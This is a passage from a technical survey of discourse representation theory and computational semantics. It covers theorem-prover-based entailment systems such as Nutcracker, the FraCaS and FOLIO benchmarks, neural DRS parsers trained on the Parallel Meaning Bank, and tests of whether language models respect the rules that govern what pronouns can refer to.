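The text alone doesn't entail this, because "murder" and "kill" are two different symbols to a theorem prover. Nutcracker therefore adds the axiom ∀e(murder(e) → kill(e)), which it derives from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that records which words name special cases of others. The proof is then short, because the text supplies Chapman, Lennon and a murder, the axiom implies that the murder is a killing, and the text contains every other condition in the hypothesis.

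### Translating the boxes

Blackburn, Bos and colleagues (2005), in *Inference and Computational Semantics*, give the translation rules. If K° is the translation of K, they are:

| In the DRS | In first-order logic |
|---|---|
| P(x₁, …, xₙ) or x = y | the same |
| [x₁, …, xₙ : C₁, …, Cₘ] | ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ(C₁° ∧ … ∧ Cₘ°) |
| ¬K | ¬K° |
| K ∨ K′ | K° ∨ K′° |
| [x₁, …, xₙ : C₁, …, Cₘ] ⇒ K | ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ((C₁° ∧ … ∧ Cₘ°) → K°) |

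"If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it" has the DRS

[x : Pedro(x), [y : donkey(y), owns(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, y)]].

1. The outer box becomes ∃x(Pedro(x) ∧ …), with the translation of the ⇒ condition still to come.
2. The rule for ⇒ turns that condition into ∀y((donkey(y) ∧ owns(x, y)) → …).
3. The right box has no referents, so only beats(x, y) is left.

The result is

∃x(Pedro(x) ∧ ∀y((donkey(y) ∧ owns(x, y)) → beats(x, y))).

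The word-for-word translation of this sentence left the last y outside the brackets. Here the rule for ⇒ takes the referent out of the left box and puts a ∀ in front of both boxes, so that ∀ binds every y.

A DRS is true in exactly the same logical models as the formula it translates into, and the formula grows only in proportion to the DRS. Blackburn and colleagues preferred to "hijack" existing provers, which specialists had spent decades making fast, rather than write one that works directly on boxes.

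The formula loses the DRS's information about which antecedents are available to later pronouns. The two earlier reports of a delegate's arrival have equivalent translations, although only one can be followed by "She registered". The program therefore has to resolve pronouns before it translates. If it picks an inaccessible antecedent, such as "a donkey" for "it" in "Pedro doesn't own a donkey. It is grey", the formula contains a variable y that no quantifier binds, and the program discards that reading.

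DRT owes much of its fame to its treatment of pronouns, but Boxer, its best-known implementation, is weakest at resolving them. Bos's *Wide-Coverage Semantic Analysis with Boxer* reports that the system produces a DRS for more than 95% of newspaper sentences and generally gets right who did what to whom, but leaves most pronouns unresolved. In a three-sentence text about cervical cancer, it found no antecedent for any of the three pronouns and added three new referents instead. It only tries to link personal pronouns to names, so in a story about a restaurant it correctly took "he" to be John, not the waiter, without using any knowledge of restaurants.

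### Why a prover needs a partner

First-order validity is undecidable, which means no program can always stop with a correct answer about whether a given formula is true in every logical model. A good prover will find a proof if one exists, given enough time and memory. If none exists, it may search forever, so failing to find a proof within a minute is little evidence that there isn't one.

A model builder, by contrast, tries to construct a model in which the formula is true, first with one individual, then with two, and so on. If it succeeds, the formula is consistent. For "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey", one individual is enough, because Pedro can be a grey donkey who owns himself. If an axiom states that Pedro isn't a donkey, the builder has to add a second individual.

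Running both programs at once, and stopping one when the other finishes, settles many cases that neither could settle alone. But some formulas remain unsettled. For example, if everything has something larger than it, nothing is larger than itself, and "larger than" is transitive, there must be infinitely many things. The prover can't refute this description because it is consistent, and the builder can't finish because it would need to build an infinite model.

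In the table, KB stands for a collection of background knowledge.

| Question | Prover tries to prove | Builder tries to make true | If the prover succeeds | If the builder succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text consistent? | ¬(KB ∧ text) | KB ∧ text | inconsistent | consistent |
| Does a new sentence add information? | (KB ∧ old text) → new sentence | KB ∧ old text ∧ ¬new sentence | it adds nothing | it adds something |

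Van der Sandt's procedure for presuppositions requires the hearer to reject unacceptable results, and these tests give a way to identify them. Blackburn and colleagues implemented the procedure in a program called DORIS, which rejects a reading if it makes the text inconsistent or adds nothing new. "Mia is a boxer. Vincent knows all boxers. Vincent doesn't know Mia" is inconsistent by logic alone. In "Mia is married. She has a husband", the second sentence adds nothing new, but the program can detect this only if its background knowledge includes the axiom that married women have husbands.

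With the same axiom, "Jody is married. Jody does not have a husband" is inconsistent if Jody is a woman. But Jody may have a wife, so the axiom is false, and a program that relies on it will reject a consistent text even though the proof contains no mistake.

Nutcracker has to check for contradictions before it looks for an entailment, because a contradiction entails everything. Bos gives the example "A fan is a useful instrument". If the program interprets "fan" as an admirer, and its background knowledge includes the fact that people aren't instruments, the text contradicts that knowledge and the two together entail any hypothesis. Nutcracker therefore tests the text and the hypothesis separately first, and reports "unknown" if either is inconsistent. It then tests whether they contradict each other, and finally whether the text entails the hypothesis.

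Reports of thoughts and statements need a richer translation. "John thinks that Mary smokes" doesn't entail that Mary smokes, but a formula that just conjoined all the conditions would entail it. Nutcracker gives every predicate an extra argument for a possible world. John and his thinking belong to the actual world w, while the smoking belongs to a world p, the content of his thought. For "know", an axiom identifies p with w, so "John knows that Mary smokes" does entail that Mary smokes.

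### Sixty-one proofs for 3,200 pairs

From 2005, researchers tested such systems in public competitions called Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE). The task is looser than logical entailment. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) describe it as deciding whether someone who reads the text would conclude that the hypothesis is true. In one pair, the authorities say that a woman is in stable condition, and the system is expected to conclude that she is. Nutcracker has an axiom that treats whatever people say as true. Bos defends this axiom for newspaper examples but admits that it doesn't account for people lying.

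In *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference* (2005), Bos and Markert tested an early version of the system on the 800 test pairs of the first competition, half of which were entailments. The prover, Vampire, found proofs for 30 pairs, and 23 of these (about 77%) were among the 400 entailments. Counting the remaining pairs as non-entailments gave an accuracy barely above chance.

| Method | Accuracy on the 800 pairs |
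|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Proofs alone | 52.0% |
| Proofs and the size of logical models | 56.2% |
| Overlap between the words | 56.9% |
| All of these combined | 57.7% |
| All of these, plus the type of pair | 61.2% |
| One of the researchers | 95% |

The second method in the table uses the model builder. If a hypothesis adds nothing to a text, the smallest logical model of both together should need no more individuals than the smallest model of the text alone. In one pair, the text describes four Venezuelan firefighters who die when their vehicle drifts onto the shoulder of a highway and hits a parked truck. The hypothesis is that four firefighters died in a car accident. Vampire found no proof because it had no information that such an event is a car accident. But the model of the text had 11 individuals and the model of both had 12, and this small difference led the system to the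 right answer. Counting how many new things a sentence mentions is not a proof, though, and has more in common with counting shared words.

The human score also flatters people a little, because the organisers had already removed a third of the original pairs after disagreements about them.

By 2014 Nutcracker could produce DRSs for nearly 98% of RTE pairs. Without background knowledge it found proofs for only 61 of the 3,200 pairs from the second and third competitions, but 54 of them (89%) were correct. Adding knowledge helped:

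| Added knowledge | Extra proofs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 12 | 11 |
| WordNet and axioms for verbs such as "know" and "say" | 21 | 18 |
| Axioms learned from RTE pairs | 52 | 46 |

One learned axiom is that someone who has a role as a character plays the part of that character. These axioms came from the competition's own data, so they might help less with other texts. All the rows together still add up to fewer than 150 proofs for 3,200 pairs.

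Bos concludes that the main obstacle is missing background knowledge, and rejects other researchers' suggestion that the translation into logic was at fault. The extra proofs support this conclusion, since the same translations yielded more proofs with the added axioms, at about the same accuracy. The 98% coverage is weaker support, because it shows only that Boxer produced some DRS, and at the time nobody had a collection of correct DRSs to compare it with. A pair can go unproved because an axiom is missing or because the DRS is wrong, and the failed proof doesn't show which.

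A system can give more answers if its standard of proof is less strict. Bill MacCartney's NatLog edits the text step by step until it becomes the hypothesis, and predicts how each edit affects the text's truth. According to Bos, NatLog finds many more entailments than Nutcracker but also makes more mistakes.

### The FraCaS test suite

The FraCaS test suite almost entirely avoids the problem of background knowledge. It came out of a European project on computational semantics that ran from January 1994 to March 1996, according to *Testing the FraCaS test suite* (Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik). The project joined groups in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Saarbrücken, Stuttgart and Cambridge, and Hans Kamp contributed to its report, *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996).

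*The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, a later version for computers, contains 346 problems from the report. Each has one to five premises and a question, usually answered "yes", "no" or "don't know". The problems cover nine areas: quantifiers, plurals, anaphora, ellipsis, adjectives, comparatives, reference to time, verbs, and attitudes such as belief. They use plain vocabulary, and the answers mostly depend on little words such as "every", "it" and "several".

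Two of the problems are about donkey sentences:

- Every customer who owns a computer has a service contract for it, and MFI is a customer that owns several computers. Does MFI have a service contract for all its computers? Yes.
- Every executive who had a laptop brought it to the meeting to take notes, and Smith is an executive who owns five laptops. Did Smith take five laptops to the meeting? Don't know.

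The grammar is nearly the same, but the first answer requires the strong reading and the second the weak one. A prover that uses the standard rule for ⇒ answers "yes" to both and gets the Smith problem wrong. If it used the weak reading throughout, it would get the MFI problem wrong. Getting both right requires a little background knowledge even here, namely that nobody needs five laptops to take notes.

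In *COLE*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) gave 95 language models a French version of all 346 FraCaS problems, with instructions but no solved examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the best score, 66.27%, which is twice what random guessing would achieve. It scored higher than newer models that reason before they answer, such as o3 and GPT-5. Beauchemin and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems still struggle with structured logical reasoning.

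The set-up may be partly responsible. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4 did not copy out a single answer exactly when asked to extract answers from a passage, and most language models scored close to 0% at picking out the ambiguous word in a sentence. Those failures look like trouble with the required answer format. If the format also lowered scores on FraCaS, 66% underestimates even the language models of 2025. The suite is also small, so a difference of one percentage point amounts to three or four problems.

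Boxer reads English, so this score doesn't show whether language models are better or worse than a logic-based system, but the two fail in different ways. A language model answers every question, and in this test even the best one was wrong about a third of the time. A prover often finds no proof, but its positive answers are usually right. LangPro, a later prover, works on expressions close to English instead of translating them into first-order formulas. Abzianidze reports in *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* that it had almost perfect precision on another entailment dataset. It was reliable enough to help find mistakes in the dataset.

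### Language models as translators

The two approaches can also be combined. A language model translates the text into formulas, as Boxer does in Nutcracker, and a prover or other solver does the reasoning. If the formulas are correct, the solver's answer is too.

Checking the formulas is hard. FOLIO, a dataset written by experts in logic, contains 487 short stories with a formula for each sentence, and conclusions that are true, false or uncertain given the story. The usual test is to have a language model translate a story and its conclusion, then see whether a prover returns the expected label. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) object that one bad formula can make a story's label wrong, so a system that mistranslates one sentence can get the same score as one that mistranslates them all. GPT-4 had scored only about 52% on this test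 when given no examples.

The label can also come out right by accident. Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025), in *LOGICPO*, used matching labels to choose good translations for training. Their own illustration is a story about the SAT, the American college admission test. One of its sentences states that the original SAT wasn't designed to match what high schools teach. The translation they selected has

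∀x(SAT(x) ∧ ¬Aligned(x)),

which means that everything in the world is an SAT and matches nothing taught in high schools. It's the same mistake as writing "everything is a grey donkey" for "every donkey is grey". The expected conclusion does follow from the selected formulas, but only because this one makes everything an SAT. So the training data rewarded a mistranslation.

The rejected translation of the same story makes a different mistake by using the predicate SAT in some sentences and SAT2016 in another. A reader sees the connection, but to a prover these are unrelated symbols. Such mismatches are a particular risk when a program translates each sentence on its own. In one test, GPT-3.5 was given four solved examples, and its translations led to the right label 52% of the time when it translated whole problems but only 7% of the time when it worked sentence by sentence. Most of the sentence-by-sentence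 failures were formulas that the prover couldn't read. A translator, like a hearer in DRT, has to add each sentence to the representation built from the earlier ones.

Brunello and colleagues divided the task into choosing predicates and writing a formula with them, and tested only the second step. They gave the language model a sentence and a list of predicates with an explanation of each, then used a solver to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference formula. They used one set of sentences from FOLIO and another of 159 logic course exercises that had never been public.

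| Language model | Logic exercises | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

Some of the gap between the two columns comes from FOLIO itself. Brunello and colleagues looked at 302 sentences that both OpenAI models had got "wrong" in all five runs, and found that the reference formula was incorrect for 93 of them. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO has

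∃x(musician(x) → loves(x, music)),

which is true as long as there is anything that isn't a musician. The formula from o3-mini had ∧, as it should. If o3-mini was right in all 93 cases, its score on the 1,565 FOLIO sentences would rise from 80% to about 86%.

The scoring method for another dataset, MALLS, can penalize correct translations and miss wrong ones. It matches up the predicates in two formulas and counts how often the formulas agree in a truth table, ignoring the quantifiers. A correct translation of "Every country located in EU is an EU country" loses an eighth of its score because it uses one predicate where the reference uses two. Replacing ∀ with ∃ does not lower the score, although it changes the meaning. *FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) still reports this score alongside newer measures.

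A language model could translate well by following surface patterns. To test for this, Brunello and colleagues mixed the correct formula with an equivalent one, two versions of its negation and three slightly altered formulas, and asked models to rank them by closeness to the sentence. The two correct formulas had to come first and the two negations last. On the logic exercises, o3-mini managed this 89% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 32%, although GPT-4o-mini had translated 84% of the same sentences correctly. Evidently, a model that can write a correct formula may still fail to recognise an equivalent one. The required order is debatable, because changing "every" to "no" may take a sentence further from its meaning than negating it does. But this objection doesn't apply to ranking the two correct formulas first, which GPT-4o-mini did only 57% of the time.

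Since then, AI systems have become very good at proofs. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory open since the late 1970s. The proofs also have versions for Lean, a proof checker that verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Mathematicians can judge separately whether that statement means what people intended, because they have agreed on exact definitions of the terms.

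Ordinary text comes without such definitions. The instructions for the people who checked MALLS translate "A turtle has a shell and can swim" with ∃, as a claim about at least one turtle, while Brunello and colleagues consider ∀ more natural. But ∀ is too strong for many sentences of this kind, such as "Birds can fly", because penguins are birds that can't. Choosing the predicates, which Brunello and colleagues left for later work, raises similar questions. A translator of the firefighter story could use a single predicate for "car accident" or describe the drifting and the collision separately, which would require an axiom to connect them. A language model can easily write that axiom, but it can just as easily write the one about married women and husbands, and a prover will accept either.

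## The Parallel Meaning Bank and neural networks that write DRSs

In 2014 nobody could say how many of Boxer's DRSs were right, because there was no collection of correct DRSs to compare them with. Computational linguists at the University of Groningen have since built one, the Parallel Meaning Bank, which can also be used to train a neural network to write DRSs. A network that reads a text and writes down its truth conditions in a form a prover can use looks much like a system that understands the text.

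### Two collections of DRSs

*Exploring Neural Methods for Parsing Discourse Representation Structures* (Van Noord, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2018) describes two collections of texts with DRSs from Groningen. The Groningen Meaning Bank (GMB) contains mostly short English newspaper texts. A parser wrote its DRSs, and people corrected only some of the mistakes. The newer Parallel Meaning Bank (PMB) contains texts in English, German, Dutch and Italian that are translations of each other. A parser also writes the first version of these DRSs, but people have fully checked and corrected some of them. The fully corrected DRSs are called gold, the partly corrected ones silver, and the uncorrected parser output bronze.

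Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, used 11,950 gold English texts from release 5.1.0 of the PMB. Most are single sentences, and they average fewer than six words. A typical one is "Mary didn't commit a crime", which has this DRS:

```
┌──────────────────────────┐
│ x                        │
├──────────────────────────┤
│ female.n.02(x)           │
│ Name(x, "Mary")          │
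│   ┌────────────────────┐ │
│ ¬ │ t  e  y            │ │
│   ├────────────────────┤ │
│   │ time.n.08(t)       │ │
│   │ t ≺ now            │ │
│   │ commit.v.01(e)     │ │
│   │ Agent(e, x)        │ │
│   │ Time(e, t)         │ │
│   │ Theme(e, y)        │ │
│   │ crime.n.01(y)      │ │
│   └────────────────────┘ │
└──────────────────────────┘
```

The predicates are word senses from WordNet, so commit.v.01 is the first sense of the verb "commit". Agent and Theme are thematic roles, which specify each participant's role in the event e. The condition t ≺ now puts the event in the past. The inner box shows the scope of the negation, which covers the crime but not Mary.

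For training, researchers now mostly use a notation by Johan Bos that has no variables. It turns the same DRS into one sequence, which runs down the left column of this table:

| Piece of the sequence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `female.n.02 Name "Mary"` | someone female whose name is Mary |
| `NEGATION <1` | a negated box inside the previous one, which holds everything that follows |
| `time.n.08 TPR now` | a time before now |
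| `commit.v.01 Agent -2 Time -1 Theme +1` | an event of committing, with its agent, time and theme |
| `crime.n.01` | a crime |

The numbers count concepts, so "Agent -2" means that the agent is Mary, two concepts before commit.v.01, and "Theme +1" means that the theme is the crime, one concept after it. Pronouns work the same way. In "Mary went for birdwatching. She saw a harrier", the entry for "she" is `female.n.02 ANA -3`, where -3 refers to Mary, three concepts back.

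### Training a parser and scoring its output

A sequence-to-sequence parser is a network that reads one sequence, the text x, and writes another, the tokens o₁, …, oₙ of a DRS. It assigns a DRS the probability

p(o₁, …, oₙ | x) = p(o₁ | x) × p(o₂ | x, o₁) × … × p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁).

Like a language model, the network is trained to predict the next token, in this case from the text and the correct DRS so far. After `commit.v.01 Agent`, for example, the correct token is -2. The network is not given a rule that -2 points to an earlier concept. After training, it has to continue from its own output, and if it leaves out a concept, later numbers can point to the wrong place.

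To score the result, a program called Counter breaks both the parser's DRS and the gold DRS into clauses and looks for the pairing of variables that makes the most clauses match. Slightly simplified, the DRS about Mary has ten:

```
b0 female.n.02 x        b1 commit.v.01 e
b0 Name x "Mary"        b1 Agent e x
b0 NEGATION b1          b1 Time e t
b1 time.n.08 t          b1 Theme e y
b1 t ≺ now              b1 crime.n.01 y
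```

If a parser writes Patient instead of Theme, nine of its ten clauses match nine of the ten gold clauses, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. If it also leaves out the clause with Time, precision is 8/9, recall is 8/10 and F1 is 0.84.

If the only mistake is to put the crime outside the negation, so that the last clause begins with b0, F1 is again 0.9, but the DRS means that there is a crime Mary didn't commit. The sentence is true and this DRS is false if there are no crimes, and the reverse holds if there are two thefts and Mary committed only one of them. In a text with 100 clauses, the same mistake would lower F1 by only 0.01.

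Most recent studies turn the DRS into a graph and score it with Smatch, which counts matching triples of two nodes and the link between them. A version named Smatch++ always finds the best possible pairing of nodes between the two graphs. Both measures have the same weakness as Counter.

### The scores since 2018

The 2018 parser by van Noord and colleagues is now outdated, but its results help in judging later ones. It read a sentence letter by letter and learned from about 4,000 gold DRSs. On 557 short test texts it scored 77.9 out of 100, against 74.3 for Boxer. Adding about 71,000 silver DRSs to the training data raised its score to 83.6. A program that printed the same DRS for every sentence scored 39.7, so a parser can score close to 40 without analysing the text at all.

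Van Noord and colleagues also checked some of the output by hand. Boxer did better than the 83.6-point parser on four of five phenomena, including pronouns (90% of 31 cases against 84%) and discourse relations and conditionals (82% of 33 against 64%), and about equally well on negation. The samples are small, and the gold DRSs started out as a parser's output, which may favour Boxer. Even so, the network was no better than Boxer in this check at handling the phenomena DRT was designed to explain, despite its nine-point lead in F1.

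Later parsers start from networks pretrained on large amounts of text. The scores below for ByT5, which processes text byte by byte, come from *Scope-enhanced Compositional Semantic Parsing for DRT* (Yang, Groschwitz and colleagues, 2024). The most recent scores come from *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?* (Zhang and Bos, 2025) and *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026).

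| Year | Parser | Training DRSs | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Boxer | – | clauses | 74.3 |
| 2018 | First PMB network | gold and silver | clauses | 83.6 |
| 2024 | ByT5 | gold | Smatch | 86.7 |
| 2024 | ByT5 | gold and silver | Smatch | 93.4 |
| 2024 | Gemma2-9B | gold | Smatch | 90.7 |
| 2025 | Gemma2-9B | gold | Smatch++ | 96.3 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | gold | Smatch++ | 88.9 |

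The rows don't form a single trend, because the test texts and the measures changed. For the gold-trained ByT5, switching from Smatch to Smatch++ raised the score from 86.7 to 90.0 without any change in the output. The same switch probably explains part of the rise for Gemma2-9B, a language model from Google. The 2026 network is less than a tenth of Gemma's size. Despite the changes in tests and measures, parsers have clearly improved a lot on short sentences.

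### Words the parser has never seen

The word "hobby" can mean a pastime or a small falcon. Given "John, a keen birdwatcher, was delighted to see a hobby", a parser that has never seen the word in training will probably copy it and add the most common sense number, which gives hobby.n.01, the pastime. The first sense is usually right, so this strategy raises scores without requiring the parser to understand the word.

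In *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations*, Zhang, Bouma and Bos (2024) replaced word senses with codes for positions in a taxonomy. WordNet arranges nouns from general to specific, and each step down adds a character to the code. Without padding, the code for food is n12331, for a beverage n123311, for an alcoholic drink n1233111 and for beer n123311111. The codes for similar concepts therefore begin with the same characters, and a network can write a nearly correct code for a concept it has never seen.

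To measure closeness, they used Wu-Palmer similarity,

similarity(s₁, s₂) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(s₁) + depth(s₂)),

where c is the most specific category that contains both concepts. A falcon and a hobby (the bird) score 0.96, and the two meanings of "hobby" score 0.09. The test for unseen concepts had 500 sentences, each with a concept that was missing from the training data and was not the word's first sense. Zhang and colleagues also tried WordNet's own identification numbers as a comparison. These are the results with ByT5:

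| Test | Word and sense | WordNet number | Taxonomy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts, exact matches | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary texts, credit for similar concepts | 89.4 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Unseen nouns | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Unseen verbs | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Unseen adjectives and adverbs | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

On exact matches, the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The taxonomy codes help most with unseen nouns, but the identification numbers, which Zhang and colleagues had expected to be fairly arbitrary, help almost as much. They are not quite arbitrary, since related words can have similar numbers, such as 107881800 for "beverage" and 107886849 for "beer". Much of the gain may come simply from preventing the network from copying the word. The similarity measure also uses the taxonomy codes, which favors the parser that learned them.

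The new mistakes are more sensible, but they are still mistakes. For "The soldier was shot in the calf", the ordinary parser wrote calf.n.01, the young cow, while the taxonomy parser wrote the code for a cheek. A cheek is at least part of a person, and it gets a similarity score of 0.58, but it is the wrong body part.

Zhang, Meng and Bos got better results by adding WordNet's definitions of the words in a sentence to the parser's input. With the definitions, Gemma2-9B's average similarity on the unseen concepts rose from 0.43 to 0.70, whereas its score on ordinary texts rose only from 90.7 to 91.4. In a text about birdwatching, it correctly chose the sense of "hobby" whose definition mentions a falcon. But in "The elegant pen glided gracefully across the tranquil lake", it chose the writing implement, although the input also included the definition of "pen" as a female swan.

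### Long texts and nested boxes

The ordinary PMB test contains few of the structures that make DRSs difficult. Of the 1,193 test texts that Yang and colleagues sorted by complexity, 972 have only one box and ten have four or more. ByT5, trained on gold data, scored 87.3 on the texts with one box and 52.5 on the ten with four or more.

Scope is especially hard for parsers that build a DRS out of the meanings of single words. The PMB has no symbol for "every" and uses two negations instead, so "Every donkey is grey" becomes

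[ : ¬[x : donkey(x), ¬[ : grey(x)]]],

which means that no donkey fails to be grey. The word "every" contributes both boxes, and "donkey" and "grey" have to go into different ones. The AMS parser, which Yang and colleagues introduced, separates the two problems. It first removes most of the information about boxes and builds the rest of the graph by combining a small graph for each word. A second network then predicts which box each word's content belongs in. For the donkey sentence it would have to link "donkey" to the outer box of "every" and "grey" to the inner one.

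Yang and colleagues tested the parsers on the ordinary texts and on 40 long ones, with about 40 words each:

| Parser | Training DRSs | Ordinary texts | Long texts | Ill-formed output on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | gold | 86.7 | 27.1 | 38% |
| AMS parser | gold | 87.1 | 48.7 | 0% |
| ByT5 | gold and silver | 93.4 | 36.6 | 40% |
| mT5 | gold and silver | 93.1 | 55.8 | 15% |

The AMS parser did far better on long texts than any sequence-to-sequence parser with the same training data, though mT5 overtook it when also trained on silver DRSs. On the ten ordinary texts with four or more boxes, the AMS parser scored 75.2. It handles pronouns crudely, marking every phrase that shares a referent with another and then linking all the marked phrases together. This fails when a text mentions two people and refers back to both, but few PMB texts are long enough for this to matter.

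Zhang and Bos tested parsers on ellipsis, where the reader must supply missing words, as in "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't". On 120 such texts, Gemma2-9B's score fell from 96.3 to 78.1. Training on 600 more examples, produced with GPT-4's help, raised it to 89.2. When Zhang and Bos read the best parser's output, they found only three texts where it had failed to copy the missing material. More of the errors came from choosing the wrong discourse relation, attaching it in the wrong place, or putting tense and negation in the wrong order. They conclude that neural parsers are good at ellipsis after all. However, 81% of the texts contained only one verb phrase that could fill the gap, so the parser usually didn't have to choose between candidates.

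An ill-formed DRS has no truth conditions, and evaluators normally give it a score of zero. In Zhang's 2026 study, 4.4% of the test outputs were ill-formed when the parser was trained on all the gold data, and 23.9% were when it was trained on only 600 texts. Often the parser wrote something like "Patient +2" and then stopped before adding two more concepts. Zhang sorted 35 ill-formed outputs by their first error, and only 3 of them broke DRT's accessibility rules.

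Zhang's solution is a program that tracks everything the DRS still needs and keeps one guaranteed way to finish it. The parser may write its preferred token only if the program can find a way to complete the DRS from there. Otherwise the parser takes the next step of the guaranteed ending. This eliminated ill-formed output and raised the score from 88.9 to 92.0. Most of the gain came from outputs that would otherwise have scored zero. Zhang notes that a valid structure can still have the wrong meaning. For example, the DRS in which there is a crime Mary didn't commit would pass every check.

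### Matching clauses and matching meanings

A theorem prover can test the meaning directly by checking whether the parser's formula is logically equivalent to the gold formula. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, compared this test with clause matching on plain descriptive sentences such as "Three boys are jumping in the leaves". They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small network, and prompted GPT-5 with instructions and five examples.

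| System | Clause matching (F1) | Logically equivalent to gold |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 69% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.80 | 51% |

Both systems got most clauses right but a large share of meanings wrong, judged against the gold formulas. Those formulas came from another parser, though, and some are odd. The one for "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench" has separate variables for the man's bench and the woman's. A translation with a single bench would be closer to the sentence but would still fail, because the gold formula doesn't entail it. Five examples are not many for learning such conventions, and Funakura and colleagues had set GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum.

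In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) found the same difficulty with newer language models and a different notation, Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS). The gold representations follow a large hand-written grammar of English, which a program called ACE uses to translate sentences into MRS and back. Given three examples, Claude Opus 5 produced exactly the gold MRS for 1.4% of sentences, compared with 50.5% for ACE. Opus mostly had the right words but not the grammar's names for them, and it often attached the arguments differently. The grammar's name for one sense of "find", for example, is `_find_v_mental`, which nobody could guess from English. Opus's Smatch score was 79.0, about the same as the 79.2 that the gold graphs themselves got after Dan replaced every predicate with nonsense.

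Opus did well in the other direction, where it received an MRS and wrote the English sentence. Dan had ACE translate that sentence back, and the result matched the original MRS almost as closely as when ACE started from the original sentence (89.8 against 91.0). So a language model can express the content of an MRS in English even when it can't write the MRS itself.

### From good parsing to understanding

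People can read the DRS that a neural parser writes, check that it is well formed, and use a theorem prover to work out what follows from it. If the parser puts the crime outside the negation, the mistake is visible in the DRS. This is an advantage for anyone who needs reliable inferences from text.

A parser's score is weaker evidence about how the network reads. Training rewards the parser for producing what the annotators would have written, however it does so. The 2018 network was trained only on a few thousand short sentences and their DRSs, and it still outscored Boxer. A modern language model starts with far more knowledge, but fine-tuning also teaches it the annotation scheme, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes. Low scores from prompting are just as hard to interpret, since Opus failed largely on the names and conventions of a grammar it had seen in only three examples.

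Zhang, Bouma and Bos used probes to look inside their parsers. They found that a network's activations reflected WordNet's hierarchy better when it was trained on taxonomy codes than when it was trained on ordinary word senses, but they had trained the first network to write out that hierarchy. An ordinary language model answers questions about Mary without writing a DRS, and none of these studies tests whether it builds one internally. To test this, researchers would have to find such a structure in a network that had no training on DRSs, move the crime out of the negated box, and see whether the network's answers about Mary change accordingly.

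## Whether language models respect the limits on pronouns

Unlike neural parsers that are trained to write DRSs, ordinary language models only predict words, but their predictions can show whether they distinguish the same cases as DRT. A language model that respects accessibility should give "It is grey" a higher probability after "Pedro owns a donkey" than after "Pedro doesn't own a donkey".

### The early tests

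Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, ran this experiment on GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2. They didn't compare the two probabilities directly, because a context can make one unrelated continuation so likely that all others become improbable. Instead they added a control sentence, "It's not a big deal", which fits either context because its "it" doesn't refer to an object. For a context C, a test sentence R and the control N, they calculated

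P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C)),

which should be higher when C introduces a referent for R to pick up.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 passed almost every item with "not". But a language model could also pass by learning that "not" often comes before an "it" that refers to nothing in particular. So Schuster and Linzen put two nouns in each context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The next sentence was about either "the dog" or "the cat", and only the one about the dog should be acceptable. Both continuations follow the same context, so the shortcut no longer helps. Schuster and Linzen made four versions of each item by swapping the nouns and the order of the clauses.

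People chose the expected sentence almost every time. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) reports that GPT-3 got all four versions right for barely more than half of the items. Random guessing would do so for only one item in 16, so GPT-3 did better than chance, but its answers often changed with the word order when they shouldn't have. The smallest GPT-2 did much worse, and for 52.3% of the items it favoured the same noun in all four versions.

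Schuster and Linzen also had GPT-3 continue the texts with sentences beginning with "the". In these continuations, 52.3% of the expressions referred back to the thing the context had introduced, and 21.1% to the thing it hadn't. For example, after a sentence about someone who managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote, "The bag is not stuffed." Only one person annotated the continuations, but mistakes like this are easy to recognise.

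Zhu and Frank used the same noun in both clauses and varied the continuation:

| Context | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | fine | odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | fine | odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | odd | fine |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | odd | odd |

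All seven language models tested, five from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and two from OpenAI, nearly always gave "The dog is very cute" a lower probability when nobody owned a dog than when one of two men did. The sentence is also odd when both men own a dog, because it doesn't settle which dog the speaker means. But only Llama 3 70B did better than chance at giving it a lower probability in that context than when John alone owned a dog. People's average ratings went in the expected direction for 75% of the items.

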